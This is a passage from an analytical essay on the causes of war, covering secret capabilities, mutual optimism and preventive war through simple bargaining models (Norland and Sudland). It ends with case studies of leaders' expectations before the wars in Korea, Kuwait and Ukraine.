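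Bas and Schub then tested whether pairs of states with higher sums were more likely to begin a militarised dispute, controlling for relative power, distance, type of government and any alliance. Mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7 to 4.3 per cent, or by about three-fifths. When they instead raised the sum of the two estimates from 0.8 to 1.3, the likelihood rose only from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent, or by about a fifth. Even at 4.3 per cent, most mutually optimistic pairs stayed out of conflict.

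Militarised disputes include threats and shows of force, so these figures are not estimates of the risk of war. The beliefs are also calculated rather than observed, and some governments may have guessed that a rival had a secret ally. A national index of capabilities would miss the skill and planning that Japan concealed in 1904. Governments may also sign secret alliances because they already expect trouble with a particular neighbour. The alliance and the dispute would then have a common cause that the controls may not capture.

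Another error probably works in the opposite direction, making the estimated effect too small. The data leave out alliances that are still unknown and public alliances with secret provisions, so the study may have counted some pairs with secrets as pairs without them.

Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. They say Serbia did not know about Austria-Hungary's secret alliance with Germany, but the case fits imperfectly because the two allies had published their treaty in 1888. Serbia still could not know how far Germany would go to support Austria-Hungary. The crisis ended without war after Germany openly took Austria-Hungary's side and Russia and Serbia gave way, as the theory predicts when a hidden source of strength becomes visible.

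### Showing a weapon in a crisis

Long doubts that governments gain much by waiting for a crisis to reveal a clandestine capability. Suppose Norland demonstrates its 25-point weapon and Sudland, now expecting to lose, accepts a quarter of the coast. Two years later, Sudland has repaired the flaw the weapon exploited. The odds are even again, so a war is worth 0.4 to Sudland, and Sudland reopens the dispute. Norland has used up its advantage and gained only two years of better terms, unless it used that time to make its gains hard to reverse.

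Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, are more hopeful. They built a formal model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender, and concluded that a rational government might reveal a secret capability in three situations:

- It is much stronger than its rival realises, and can reveal a weapon instead of making a direct show of force.
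- The two sides are about equal, but the rival is taking reckless risks and may reconsider if it sees that it has misjudged the balance.
- Its forces have done badly in another war, and it wants to stop rivals from lowering their estimates of its strength.

Their main illustration is a Chinese air and naval quarantine of Taiwan. Instead of aircraft carriers and bombers, the United States might send a smaller force and demonstrate a technology it had kept secret. This would work only if Chinese intelligence noticed the demonstration and explained its importance to China's leaders. Based on the third situation, Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States would, because Russia had performed poorly in Ukraine.

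They used a model partly because most states conceal or exaggerate their power, which makes the historical record unreliable. The model can show when a disclosure makes sense, but not how often one has stopped a war. The third situation also makes the first less convincing. If governments show off new weapons whether they are weak or strong, a rival has little reason to take a display as a sign of strength. Only a demonstration that a weaker state could not stage would be informative. A leader who is gambling to avoid a loss may also carry on even after learning that the odds are worse than he thought.

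Jensen and colleagues warn that revealing a secret weapon could escalate a crisis or give the adversary time to develop countermeasures. Their disagreement with Long is partly about what a government wants. Two years of peace may be worth making a weapon less effective if the government is about to be drawn into a war, but probably not if it wants a lasting advantage.

### When secrecy keeps the peace

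A secret can reduce the risk of war if the rival suspects it exists. Suppose Sudland thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Norland has the 25-point weapon. Sudland then rates its own chances at 45 per cent instead of 50, and would leave Norland up to 0.65 of the coast. That is just enough to satisfy Norland if it does have the weapon.

Sudland might still gamble on a low offer. Norland would accept 0.65 with or without the weapon, but 0.40 would be enough only if it had no weapon. By the threshold that Slantchev and Tarar derived for such gambles, Sudland offers 0.65 only if it puts the probability of a weapon above about 56 per cent. A vague suspicion therefore makes a settlement possible, but Sudland offers it only if the suspicion is strong. A strong suspicion benefits Norland even if it has no weapon, because it receives 0.65 instead of 0.40.

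Governments can encourage a rival's fears about their secret capabilities. According to Jensen and colleagues, RAND Corporation researchers proposed in 1987 that the United States deliberately reveal some capabilities to exploit Soviet anxiety about American technology. The disclosures would make the Soviets less sure what else the United States might be hiding.

Some statistical evidence supports the idea that doubt promotes caution. Chicago Policy Review's *Robert Schub* describes a study that challenged a consensus that evenly matched states, whose wars are the hardest to predict, are more inclined to fight. The study mainly found that war is unlikely under such uncertainty. But a government that knows it cannot predict how a war would go differs from one that is confidently wrong. Russia's leaders were confident in 1904, and China's hidden army in Korea made the Americans bolder in 1950.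 A perfectly kept secret cannot make a rival cautious, because the rival does not suspect it.

Secrecy can also keep the peace by hiding a coming shift in power. Suppose that Norland and Sudland are evenly matched today, but Norland is building a weapon that will raise its chance of winning a war to 90 per cent next year. Sudland's one-in-ten chance will then only just balance the cost of fighting, so war will be worth nothing to it and Norland will be able to demand the whole coast. If Sudland learns of the weapon now, it can fight for an even chance of keeping the coast permanently, which is worth 0.4 after costs, or it can wait and hold the coast for at most a year before losing it all. Sudland will attack unless that year is worth more than 0.4.

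Fearon points out that such a war happens partly because the two governments agree about their relative power. Norland would like to promise not to use its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. If Sudland does not know about the weapon, it has no reason to attack and will accept an even split.

Secrecy can keep the peace in this way only until the weapon is ready. From then on, Norland wants at least 0.80 of the coast, while Sudland still thinks the sides are equal and will leave Norland no more than 0.60. To avoid a war, Norland must either convince Sudland that the weapon exists or give up the gains it could make by fighting. If Norland can show the weapon safely, hiding it first and revealing it later keeps the peace, though Sudland loses the coast without a chance to defend it.

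### What transparency can fix

Van Evera, who considers false optimism the most common real cause of war, advises governments to promote transparency. His advice suits the case where Norland and Sudland each hide a 15-point advantage. If both reveal their advantages and neither can counter the other's, they agree that the odds are even and can settle anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60.

One disclosure would be enough to make a settlement possible. If only Norland reveals its advantage, it still rates its chances at 65 per cent, because it does not know Sudland's secret, but Sudland now rates its own at 50 per cent. Norland will accept as little as 0.55 and Sudland will concede up to 0.60, so they can settle on terms that favour Norland, although the true odds are even. The government that discloses first therefore gets better terms, provided that its advantage survives disclosure.

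Alliances are good candidates for disclosure because an ally can still fight after the treaty is public. The rival may look for allies of its own, but it cannot undo the first alliance by repairing a flaw. Publishing a treaty would also remove the kind of misjudgement that Bas and Schub studied.

If Sudland learned of Norland's clandestine 25-point weapon and repaired the flaw it exploits, the two sides would be evenly matched and could settle. A leak might therefore prevent a war, although Norland would never volunteer the information. But repairs take time. If Norland discovered that they had begun, it would have to attack before they were finished or lose its advantage, so a leak could also cause a war.

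A rival may not learn much about a military's strength from seeing its equipment. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies, in which Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck in plain view, while American ships stored missiles inside their hulls. The Soviet ships looked more formidable, although the American technology was far better. Similarly, an inspector who counted Japanese regiments in 1904 would have learned little about how well they would fight. To correct false optimism, governments would have to let rivals watch realistic exercises or tests, but rivals could also learn the most from these about how to beat them.

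Complete transparency would still be better than suspicion in the simple bargaining example. If Sudland knew for certain whether Norland had the weapon, it would offer 0.65 if Norland had it and 0.40 if not, and Norland would accept. Suspicion protects the peace better only where the terms cannot adjust. For example, a weak government that refuses to make concessions may be safe only while its neighbour is unsure how weak it is. Partial transparency can also do harm. In Fey and Ramsay's poison-gas example, two countries that would have stayed at peace went to war because one had learned what the other possessed.

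A coming shift in power is the clearest case against Van Evera's advice. Disclosing a finished weapon may persuade a rival to settle, but disclosing one a year from completion gives the rival a reason to attack and the time to do so.

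## Windows of opportunity and fear of decline

A government can judge the present balance of strength correctly and still start a war because it fears the balance will shift against it. Van Evera counts sharp shifts in power among his five conditions for war and calls them windows. A window of opportunity is a period of advantage that a state expects to end, and a window of vulnerability is a period of weakness that a rival may exploit. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both.

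In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. He sums up its logic as "better now than later". Historians had long described particular wars as preventive, but scholars began to treat the coming shift itself as a cause of war only in the 1980s. A 1987 article by Levy was among the first to do so.

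A state that fights a preventive war wants a war soon so that it does not have to fight a worse one later. A state pre-empts when it expects an attack at any moment and wants to strike first, but it would rather have no war at all. Better warning of attacks would reassure a state considering pre-emption but not one considering preventive war.

### Why the rising state cannot buy peace

Suppose the disputed coast yields revenue worth 1 in each of two periods, and Norland and Sudland must divide it each period. Norland is now the declining state. Both governments know that Norland would win a war with probability p1 in the first period but only p2 in the second. A war in the first period gives the winner all the revenue from both periods, and fighting costs Norland c_A and Sudland c_B. Norland therefore expects 2p1 − c_A from attacking at once.

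If Norland keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole revenue, 1. In the second period Sudland could expect 1 − p2 − c_B from a war and will not settle for less, so Norland can keep at most p2 + c_B. Even if Sudland concedes everything today, Norland does better to attack when

2p1 − c_A > 1 + p2 + c_B

Suppose that fighting costs each side 0.1. If Norland's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.2, war is worth 1.7 to it and peace at most 1.3, so it attacks. If the fall is only from 0.6 to 0.4, war is worth 1.1 and peace up to 1.5. Sudland can then prevent war by giving Norland between 0.6 and 0.8 of the first period's revenue, depending on how the two expect to divide the second period's.

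Neither government is mistaken in the case that ends in war. Both agree that Norland's chances of winning are 0.9 now and 0.2 later. Sudland expects only 0.1 from the war. Both would be better off than in a war if Sudland gave up all of today's revenue and 0.8 of tomorrow's, since Norland would then get 1.8 and Sudland 0.2. But tomorrow Sudland will be able to get at least 0.7 by threatening to fight. Norland knows this, so it does not believe Sudland's promise to take only 0.2, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

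Sharing information can correct mutual optimism, but it would not help here, because Norland and Sudland already agree about the odds. To avoid war, they would have to slow the shift in power or find an outsider strong enough to make Sudland keep its word.

Rearranging the condition shows how large the shift must be:

p1 − p2 > (1 − p1) + c_A + c_B

Norland attacks only if the expected fall in its chance of winning exceeds its present chance of losing plus the total cost of the war. In the first case, the fall is 0.7 and the sum is 0.3. In the second, the fall is 0.2 and the sum is 0.6, so Norland does not attack. With these costs, a state whose present chance of winning is 0.6 or less would never attack, however far it expected that chance to fall. This fits Levy's observation that weaker states rarely start preventive wars.

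The result changes if the two states have to divide the revenue in each of ten periods instead of two. If Norland's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today and 0.05 from the second period on, war now is worth 2.9 to it, while the best possible peace is worth 1.55. Norland would then choose a war it expects to lose, because a 0.3 chance of winning ten periods' revenue is worth more than one good period followed by nine poor ones.

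### How windows damage diplomacy

A coming shift in relative strength gives the declining state a reason to fight now, but the rising state an equally good reason to wait. In 1941, for example, some American officials tried to put off a conflict with Japan until American forces were stronger. Van Evera argues that the two pressures do not cancel out because windows also make it harder for the rising state to reach the settlement it wants.

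One reason a shift in power makes a settlement harder to reach is that the declining side expects the rising side to break it later. Palestinian Arab leaders in the 1930s doubted any accord with the Zionists partly because they expected the Zionists to break it once Jewish numbers and power had grown. Van Evera concludes that a settlement is easy only if it freezes the two sides' relative power, which diplomats can seldom arrange.

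A rising state also has reason to hide its aims, since airing a grievance might provoke an attack while it is still weak. Hitler said in 1933 that his one great task was to secure peace in the world, and his propaganda minister later remarked that France should have attacked Germany at that stage. The deception delayed British and French rearmament. In Van Evera's account, it also misled Germany's own elite, who underestimated the coalition they would eventually face because the United States did not react to aims it could not see.

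The declining state becomes readier to gamble in a crisis. It may not want war, but war now looks less bad than it would if the state expected to stay strong. Some leaders treat a crisis as a test of a rival's intentions. German officials in 1914 argued that Russia's response to an attack on Serbia would show whether it meant to fight. If Russia fought now, they reasoned, it would have fought later anyway, and Germany was better off finding out early. The argument overlooks the possibility that Russia would fight over Serbia in 1914 but would not start a war in 1917.

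Windows also cut diplomacy short. Stalin wanted bases in Finland before Germany could turn east, and he attacked in 1939 before the Finns had realised that refusing him meant war. Van Evera thinks they would probably have made enough concessions if they had had more time to understand the danger. In 1950 the American victory at Inchon left North Korea's army shattered but able to regroup. Within twelve days President Truman decided to send troops into North Korea, before China had conveyed a clear warning.

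Haste can produce false optimism, because leaders who think they must decide quickly have less time to find out that they are wrong. For the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers found the case for an air attack compelling. They did not develop the idea of a quarantine until the fourth day, and did not see that a pledge not to invade Cuba might help until several days after that.

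The danger of war can remain after a shift in power is over. The state that has risen wants privileges to match its new strength, while the other state fears that one concession will invite more demands. Van Evera cites Germany before 1914, which wanted a larger empire that the other powers would not concede.

### Whether states jump through windows

Historians have recorded "now or never" arguments before many wars. A. J. P. Taylor even said that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Levy also names declines that did not lead to war. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from building nuclear weapons.

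Long before his survey of wars since 1945, Richard Ned Lebow questioned whether states act on such chances in *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984). Van Evera counts him among the sceptics, along with A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, who suggest that the rising state is more likely than the declining one to start the war. Lebow has since criticised deterrence theory as a theory of "opportunity" that assumes adversaries look for chances to exploit. His doubt applies more to windows of opportunity than to windows of vulnerability, because a government that ignores a good chance to attack may still fight when it is afraid to wait.

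Van Evera looked at how leaders behaved in Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945, and the United States from 1950 to 1954. He did not test whether wars are more frequent when windows are large, because measuring windows across history would have taken a huge effort. The American case is the most useful for judging the sceptics, because the window opened and no preventive war followed.

American defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, which gave the United States a large but temporary lead over the Soviet Union. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that American policy hardened as this lead grew. In 1950–51 the United States planned only a mild response to an attack on Berlin, but from 1952 it planned for general war. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment, but he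 did not start one. Van Evera accepts this as a limit on the theory. American leaders expected the war to be costly, and they expected the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States but not overtake it.

Leaders' own words are unreliable evidence for the other two cases, because a leader who wants war for other reasons will still say that time is short. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that Germany had to strike or face certain annihilation sooner or later, but Van Evera himself says that Hitler relied largely on such arguments to win over sceptical generals who had plotted against war the year before. Van Evera's better evidence is that the order of Hitler's attacks followed his opportunities more closely than his ideology, which called for expansion in the east and gave him little reason to want a war with Britain.

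Levy asks what strengthens the motive for preventive war, rather than which wars were "preventive", because nearly all wars have several causes and he knows of none for which fear of decline was enough by itself. His conditions include a decline that looks large, fast and permanent, and a rival that seems likely to exploit it. In the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and appeased it while rearming. A state that can find allies or build up its own forces also has less reason to attack. However, preventive war "promises deliverance" from the danger, in the words of Military Strategy Magazine, while these alternatives leave the state living with it.

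The kind of government may matter too. Randall Schweller claimed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever begun a preventive war. Levy thinks this goes too far, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is hard to reconcile with it. Israeli leaders feared the effect of a large Czech arms sale to Egypt and believed that another war was inevitable. It is plausible that democracies are less likely to begin preventive wars, since elected leaders face the political damage from a war at once but can leave the dangers of waiting to their successors.

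### Real and imagined windows

Van Evera thinks perhaps ten of the wars he discusses would not have started without a window, real or imagined. He quotes Bismarck's description of preventive war as "suicide for fear of death", and he counts few cases in which the attacker gained from using the window: Japan in 1904, Israel in 1967 and the United States against Iraq in 1991. In the others, including France in 1792 and 1870 and the Confederacy in 1861, he judges that the window did not exist or was too small to use.

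Part of his explanation is that defence is usually easier than leaders suppose. Imagine that Norland has twice as many troops as Sudland but expects to have half as many as Sudland in three years. If an attacker needs only a slight advantage, Norland can conquer Sudland today but could be conquered in three years. If an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender, neither can conquer the other at either time, so Norland has no window of opportunity even though the ratio of forces will reverse.

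Two mistakes can lead a government to imagine a window. It may expect a decline that is not coming, or it may be right about the decline but wrong to think that it can win now. Japan made the second mistake in 1941. It really was about to lose its naval lead, but Van Evera says that its window, though large, was not large enough to reward the use of force. Imagined windows of this second kind are partly cases of false optimism.

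### How optimism makes a window look usable

The two-period example shows how the causes combine. Suppose Norland's true chance of winning is 0.70 now and 0.25 later, and war would cost Norland 0.20 and Sudland 0.10. If Norland's ministers know all this, they keep the peace. The table shows what happens if they get one of these numbers wrong.

| What Norland's ministers believe | Chance now | Chance later | Cost to Norland | War now is worth | Best peace is worth | Result |
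|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.35 | peace |
| Their army is better than it is | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.35 | war |
| The war will be short and cheap | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.35 | war |
| The decline will be worse than it will | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.15 | war |

In the second and third rows, Norland's ministers are too optimistic about fighting now. In the last row, they judge the present war correctly but are too pessimistic about the future. In all three cases they would tell their parliament that war is better now than later, so a historian who finds that statement in the archives can't tell from it alone which mistake they made.

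In the one-period model, underrating the cost of war could not by itself rule out a settlement. In the third row it does, because Sudland has already offered everything it has now and cannot make a binding promise about the future. A plan for a quick victory is therefore especially dangerous when the government that holds it fears decline.

### Germany in 1914

Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917. According to Levy, Germany's military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might be unable to win a war against Russia and France together. During the July crisis Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that "we shall never hit it again so well as we do now". The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also thought that if war had to come, it would be better now than in a year or two.

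Some Russian leaders saw the same trend. General Janushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, later said they had known that Germany wanted war at that moment because Russia's armaments programme was unfinished. So the two general staffs seem to have agreed about which way power was shifting, as in the example where both sides know the odds and fight anyway. If Russia's leaders knew that time was on their side, they should have given way over Serbia and waited, and Levy leaves open why they didn't. They may have misjudged the present balance, looked at different parts of it, or been thinking mainly of politics at home.

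German leaders feared Russia, but to think that a war in 1914 would help them, they also had to expect to win quickly. Germany could mobilise about a month faster than Russia, and planned to use the time to defeat France before turning east. A month's head start is worth little in a war that lasts four years. On 30 July Moltke argued against further talks, saying that if they failed, the delay would leave Germany to enter the war in the worst conditions. His fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 and his fear of losing the head start both pushed Germany towards war, but the second made sense only if speed would decide the outcome.

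In his lecture notes, Van Evera lists Germany in 1914 under two causes of war, fear of a rival's growth and excessive optimism about allies. He adds that the hurried crisis left too little time for warnings, so Germany misread Britain.

A remark by Bethmann Hollweg in early 1918 suggests that Germany's hopes were modest. He said that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war" and recalled the soldiers' claim that "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years!" Avoiding defeat is a much smaller hope than marching into Paris. But he said this more than three years into the war, when he had good reason to present it as one Germany had been driven to.

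Historians disagree about what German leaders intended. Levy follows Fritz Fischer, who held that they wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilise first, so that it would take the blame. Van Evera thinks Bethmann Hollweg saw a window too small to justify choosing a war with Russia, France and Britain but large enough to justify risking one to crush Serbia. Luigi Albertini put heavy responsibility on Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, for resorting to mobilisation before diplomacy had failed. Trachtenberg notes that diplomatic historians have generally treated the wish to strike before the military balance worsens as only a marginal cause of war.

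If Fischer is right, fear of decline was the motive, and optimism about a quick victory made the war look worth starting. If Bethmann Hollweg was only risking war, then optimism that Russia would back down also mattered. The evidence for the fear is strong on either reading. It is much harder to show that fear would have been enough to lead Germany into war if its leaders had firmly expected the fighting to last four years. Germany arguably had a better opportunity for war in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan, and did not take it.

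### Japan in 1941

Japan's position was unusual because so many advantages were due to end together. It had secretly begun a large naval programme in 1937, while the United States began building on a large scale only after France fell in 1940. Japan would therefore have the stronger navy in the Pacific in 1941–42 but lose its lead soon afterwards. The war in Europe had left French, Dutch and British colonies in Asia poorly defended. In July 1941 the United States imposed an oil embargo, leaving Japan with stocks for two years at most. Japanese planners also wanted to attack in winter, when the Soviet Union could not easily strike them from the north.

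Few of the Japanese leaders who decided on war in 1941 thought Japan could outlast the United States, which had about ten times its industrial power. Prime Minister Konoye later recalled that Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told him in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in a second or third year of war. In September 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Admiral Nagano, claimed only that "at the present time we have a chance to win a war", and went on to say that Japan was getting weaker and the enemy stronger.

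Japan's leaders attacked because they thought that waiting was worse. Tojo, who became prime minister in October, said that Japan would have no oil for its forces in two years and feared that it would become "a third-class nation" if it "just sat tight". Levy treats Japan as an important exception to the rule that weaker states do not fight preventively. He cites the political scientist Dale Copeland, who explains the attack as the lesser of two evils. The same logic applies in the ten-period example, where a state with a 0.3 chance of winning prefers war because its chance will soon fall to 0.05.

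Tojo's fears also reflected the commitment problem. He feared that the United States would use any agreement to gain strength and then attack once the balance had shifted. Renewed oil deliveries would have removed one reason to strike soon, but American shipyards would have kept building ships. Still, this was not a pure commitment problem, because the United States was far from conceding everything. In mid-October Konoye thought a compromise was possible, but Tojo opposed exploring it because it would take too long.

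Japan's leaders were also falsely optimistic. Their plan assumed that Germany would win in Europe, and they hoped that the Americans would lack the will for a long war. Van Evera points out that the top policy group never seriously discussed the chances of beating the United States and Britain. When two ministers asked for one more day to think, Tojo insisted on a decision within two days, even if they had to meet all night. Van Evera suggests that if Japan had waited until the spring of 1942, a German victory would have looked doubtful and the war might never have happened.

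A more accurate estimate of American industrial capacity would probably not have stopped the attack, since Japan's leaders already expected the United States to outproduce them. Better knowledge of American resolve or of Germany's prospects might have stopped it, because Japan's leaders would have seen that they could not end the war in the short time they were able to fight it.

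## What leaders expected before four wars

To judge whether false optimism caused a war, a historian can ask what each government's leaders expected before the fighting, what evidence they had, and who disagreed with them. The historian can then ask whether accurate estimates would have led to a settlement, or at least to one side leaving the other alone. This last question is the hardest, because a government can badly misjudge a war and still choose it after learning the truth.

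The best evidence of what leaders expected comes from telegrams, recordings and forecasts made before anyone knew the result. Later accounts are less reliable because losers tend to remember having no choice, and winners tend to forget their doubts. Good records survive for some of the leaders who went to war over Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990–91. Historians have much less for Ukraine in 2022, and very little for the war with Iran that began in 2026.

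### North Korea's attack in June 1950

Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, could not attack the South without Soviet weapons and Stalin's consent, and he spent about a year asking for them. Stalin turned him down in March 1949, and the Soviet Politburo refused again in September. It judged that the North was not strong enough and that the war would drag on, giving the Americans an excuse to intervene. Stalin changed his mind early in 1950. By then the Chinese communists had won their civil war, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and he thought the United States was less likely to fight.

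Kim visited Moscow that April and promised a quick war. According to the Soviet summary of the talks, he expected to win in three days, with the help of an uprising in the South, before the Americans had time to react. Stalin was less sure, and warned Kim that Soviet troops would not rescue him and that he would have to ask Mao for help if things went wrong.

Kim judged the South Korean army correctly. His forces had Soviet tanks, the South had none, and Seoul fell in three days. A week before the attack, the US Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that the North could take the city. But the expected uprising never happened, and American troops were fighting in Korea within two weeks. Lee Jong-eun, a political scientist writing in The Korea Times in July 2026, attributes the war to overconfidence that capturing Seoul quickly would reunify the country.

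Kim and Stalin had grounds for thinking that the Americans would stay out. The last American combat troops had left South Korea in June 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that did not include the country. A Soviet spy who had read every American war plan that spring would probably have reported that the United States did not intend to defend the South. Truman decided to fight only after the invasion, and before it he might have made the same wrong forecast himself.

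Stalin probably would not have approved the invasion of South Korea if he had correctly forecast the American response. He considered the same attack in 1949 and 1950, and approved it only when he thought American intervention was less likely. The comparison between the two years is unusually close but imperfect, because the Soviet bomb and Mao's victory had also strengthened his position. Peace could have lasted without a bargain between the two Korean governments. Both wanted to unite the country by force, but without its patron's support for a war, each would have had to keep tolerating the other.

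### The American advance towards the Yalu

On 3 October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. American officials thought he was bluffing, partly because they distrusted the ambassador. The troops crossed later that month and headed for the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. On 12 October the CIA judged a full-scale Chinese intervention possible but not probable that year. Three days later General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, told Truman that there was very little chance of it, and that American aircraft would slaughter any Chinese army that tried to reach Pyongyang. Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu in force on 19 October.

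China's secrecy explains much of this mistake, but less of it as the weeks went on. Chinese units attacked in late October, and UN forces took prisoners. When the Chinese broke off the fighting in early November, MacArthur's staff estimated that at most about 70,000 of them were in Korea, less than a quarter of the true figure. On 24 November MacArthur launched an offensive that he hoped would let some of his soldiers go home by Christmas, and the Chinese struck back the next day. The Americans lacked evidence of China's plans in early October, but by late November they had some and explained it away, so overconfidence explains the November decision better than the October one.

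Some allies disagreed. That November, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, proposed leaving a demilitarised zone south of the river. MacArthur compared the idea to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

China's leaders were far from certain of success in Korea. Several of Mao's colleagues opposed intervention, and Mao hesitated when Stalin would not promise immediate air cover. They intervened largely because an American army on their border seemed worse than the risk of defeat. Mao became more optimistic after his troops began winning. In January 1951, while they held Seoul, China rejected a United Nations proposal for a ceasefire. It agreed to talks that summer, after losing the city and suffering heavy defeats.

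If Truman had known how many Chinese soldiers were waiting, he would very likely have stopped further south. Whether this would have satisfied China is less clear. In a telegram of 14 October, Mao planned to dig in north of Pyongyang and hold off attacking for six months if the Americans did not attack his line. This suggests that a halt could at least have allowed time for diplomacy. But in other messages that month, he wrote of driving the Americans out of Korea altogether.

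### Kuwait, 1990–91

Saddam Hussein recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the recordings after invading Iraq in 2003. The recordings are valuable because the speakers did not expect outsiders to hear them. But they are less useful for learning what Saddam's advisers believed, since few dared to contradict him. Little of the material dates from the weeks when he decided to invade Kuwait.

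The most revealing document from the summer of 1990 is the Iraqi transcript of Saddam Hussein's meeting with the American ambassador on 25 July. Saddam told her that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. In August he told an American television interviewer that air forces had never decided a war on the ground. He only had to believe that Iraq could inflict more casualties than the Americans would accept, even if it could not defeat them.

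Hardly anyone in Baghdad had the chance to argue with Saddam. Iraqi commanders told American researchers many years later that the army's chief of staff learned of the invasion only after it began. The commanders had a reason to distance themselves from a disaster, but their account fits the secrecy with which Saddam ran his government.

Many Americans made the opposite mistake. Published forecasts of American casualties ranged from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and the Senate approved the use of force by only 52 votes to 47. The ground war lasted about a hundred hours, and about 150 Americans died in action during the whole campaign. The bargaining model implies that such exaggerated fears should make a settlement easier, because a government that has them will concede more to avoid fighting. But President George H. W. Bush conceded almost nothing. He had ruled out any reward for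 the invasion and expected to win even if casualties were high.

If Saddam had known in July 1990 that half a million American troops would come, he would probably have left Kuwait alone or seized only a strip of land along the border. By January 1991, better information might no longer have been enough to make him withdraw. In recordings from the 1980s, after the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran, he told his advisers that Washington was conspiring against him. If he still thought the United States meant to destroy him whatever he did, he had little reason to believe that withdrawing would make him safe.

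In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, the political scientist Alexandre Debs (2024) notes that a threat works only when it comes with a believable promise not to attack if the other side complies. Very strong states have trouble making that promise believable, even though their threats are easy to believe. His examples are the later dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq and the case of Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme after 2003, and rebels with NATO's support killed him in 2011.

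Five weeks of bombing did change Saddam's terms. On 22 February 1991, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw over three weeks. Bush demanded a faster withdrawal, and the ground war began two days later. In a recording from that day, Saddam complains that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, has tricked him. Blainey would expect fighting to bring the two sides' estimates of their relative strength together in this way. But Saddam afterwards counted the war as a success because his government had survived it, so even such a lopsided war did not produce full agreement about who had won.

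### Ukraine, 2022

Debs notes that Russia was about five times as strong as Ukraine on a standard index of national capabilities. President Putin spoke of his compatriots' "invincible force". Orders captured by Ukrainian troops indicate that Russian commanders planned to take Kyiv within days and finish the main fighting in about ten days. On 26 February, two days into the invasion, a Russian state news agency briefly published an article, evidently prepared in advance, celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia.

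A few Russians disagreed publicly. Three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, argued in a Moscow military weekly that Ukrainians would fight hard and Russia would not win quickly. Historians don't yet know whether anyone told Putin the same thing in private.

The expectations of Ukraine's leaders are harder to establish. In January 2022 President Zelensky publicly played down the danger of a full invasion and asked foreign governments not to spread panic. He may have doubted the warnings or wanted to protect the economy. Ukraine's defence minister went to the Pentagon to ask for better weapons, so the government evidently meant to resist and thought such weapons would help.

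*The Expert Trap and the Next War*, an essay on Western forecasts, sorts forecasters by whether they expected Russia to invade Ukraine and whether they expected the invasion to succeed quickly. For the first question, it draws on a good source, a seminar that the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, held a week before the invasion. Three of his four experts said Putin was bluffing, and the fourth, Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, said he would invade.

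American intelligence agencies knew a great deal about Putin's plans and correctly expected an invasion, but they overrated his army and thought Ukraine would fall quickly. American officials turned the Ukrainian minister away because they saw no point in arming a country that would collapse within days. Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian armed forces, wrote that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine. Dara Massicot, then at the RAND Corporation, thought Russian air and missile strikes would "likely prove decisive". According to the essay, very few people expected Russia both to invade and to fail.

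Debs argues from this agreement that Putin's mistake need not have been irrational. If most Western analysts, who had no reason to flatter the Russian army, reached his conclusion from the balance of forces, an unbiased person could have reached it too. This is a useful check on hindsight, but it doesn't clear Putin completely. Analysts who count the same tanks and read one another's work can all be wrong for the same reason, and Putin could have learned more than they could about the state of his own troops.

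Not all of the analysts predicted the result that Putin wanted. Rob Lee, then a doctoral student who had foreseen the invasion, told the British Parliament that Ukraine would lose a conventional fight, but he did not believe that Russia could successfully occupy the country. Putin needed Ukrainians to accept the government he gave them after their army was defeated, and he had much less expert support for expecting that.

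### How a strong state and a weak one can both be hopeful

Debs wanted to explain why two rational governments might both see a way to win even when everyone knows which is stronger. In his model, the strong state hopes its enemy lacks the capability to survive the first battle. The weak state hopes to survive that battle and find that the strong state lacks the resolve to keep fighting.

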